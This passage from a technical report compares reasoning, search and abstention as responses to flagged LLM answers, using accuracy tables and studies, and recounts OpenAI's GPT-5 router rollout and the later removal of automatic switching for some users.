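### Reason longer, look it up or abstain

When the detector flags an answer, the system can abstain instead of reasoning. The next table again uses Qwen3-8B and the same detector, which flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and assumes that the flags are independent of the effect reasoning would have. In the last column, a right answer scores 1, an error scores −1 and an abstention scores 0.

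| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 52.2% | 47.8% | 0% | 4 |
| Always reasons | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0% | 13 |
| Reasons when flagged | 60.1% | 39.9% | 0% | 20 |
| Abstains when flagged | 41.7% | 9.6% | 48.7% | 32 |

Reasoning gives the most right answers, but abstaining gives by far the fewest wrong ones. After a flag, reasoning produces a right answer only 38% of the time, so with this penalty it is better to give no answer. If errors cost nothing, reasoning is better. A search would beat abstention if it led to a right answer for more than half of the flagged questions. (The data count a few abstentions as wrong answers, so the real error rates would be slightly lower.)

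The best response also depends on what caused the error. When the model lacks a fact, reasoning can do little, but a search can supply the evidence. In Qiu and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 models, web search generally helped more than reasoning.

Abstaining also works well when a model lacks a fact. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained often, gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini but only two percentage points fewer right ones. The two models differ in other ways, but the small drop in right answers suggests that most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong.

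The evidence favors reasoning when the problem is a faulty inference. In *ThinkJev*'s date comparisons, reasoning raised accuracy from 35.5% to 99.0%. A search would add little because the question already contains the dates, and abstaining would lose answers that the model can work out.

Reasoning can do harm when a question has no definite answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested whether models recognize such questions. They did so in 77.1% of trials when told to answer directly, 66.5% when given the shortest reasoning instruction, and 62.1% when told to reason at the greatest length. On comparable questions that did have an answer, reasoning made almost no difference. A system that reasons whenever a question is flagged could therefore replace a correct "this can't be determined" with an invented answer.

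A developer usually can't tell from a detector's score which of these problems caused the flag. They could also look at the type of question, sending calculations to the reasoning mode and questions about names and dates to a search engine. None of the experiments above compared all three responses on the same flagged answers, so there is no direct measurement of how much this would help.

### What is in use

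Routing reached a mass audience with GPT-5. The day after its release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been broken for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". In the post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman promised to adjust how the router chose, show users which model was answering and make it easier to turn reasoning on by hand. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) also reported the failure.

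Some complaints were about routing itself. thezvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes a user who called the router a total mistake because it meant choosing the reasoning model by hand for everything. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Fortune (2025) that the router might be sending parts of one query to different models, but could not confirm this. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users and said it had fixed the faulty routing.

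Four months later, on 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for most of its users, those on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. It made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents this as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts more weight on users' expectation that faster means better. A router that improves answers can still fail as a product if users dislike waiting or if it costs the company too much.

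The router was still choosing between the Instant and reasoning models in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*.

Developers who run their own models can install vLLM Semantic Router, which includes a hallucination detector called HaluGate, but they would have to connect the detector to the reasoning switch themselves. The router's documentation doesn't list an option to rerun a question with reasoning on when HaluGate flags an answer.

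| Combination | Status |
|---|---|
| Router in ChatGPT | In use since August 2025; removed for free and Go users in December 2025 |
| Open-source router for vLLM | Available for developers to install |
| HaluGate | Optional and off by default; a flag can warn, block or log |
| *Thinkless* and *AdaptThink*, which train a model to choose its mode | Research |
| Reasoning triggered by a doubtful direct answer (*DART*, *ThinkJev*) | Research, with public code |

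*ThinkJev* is the closest of the research systems to a usable product because it comes with a server that accepts requests in the format of TypeSafe's commercial decision service. TypeSafe's service already returns a confidence score with each decision. According to Ding and colleagues, the company's advice for low scores includes passing the decision to a person.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it planned to combine the fast and reasoning models into one. A later OpenAI help page lists a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as both the default for free and Go users and the model behind their "Think" option.
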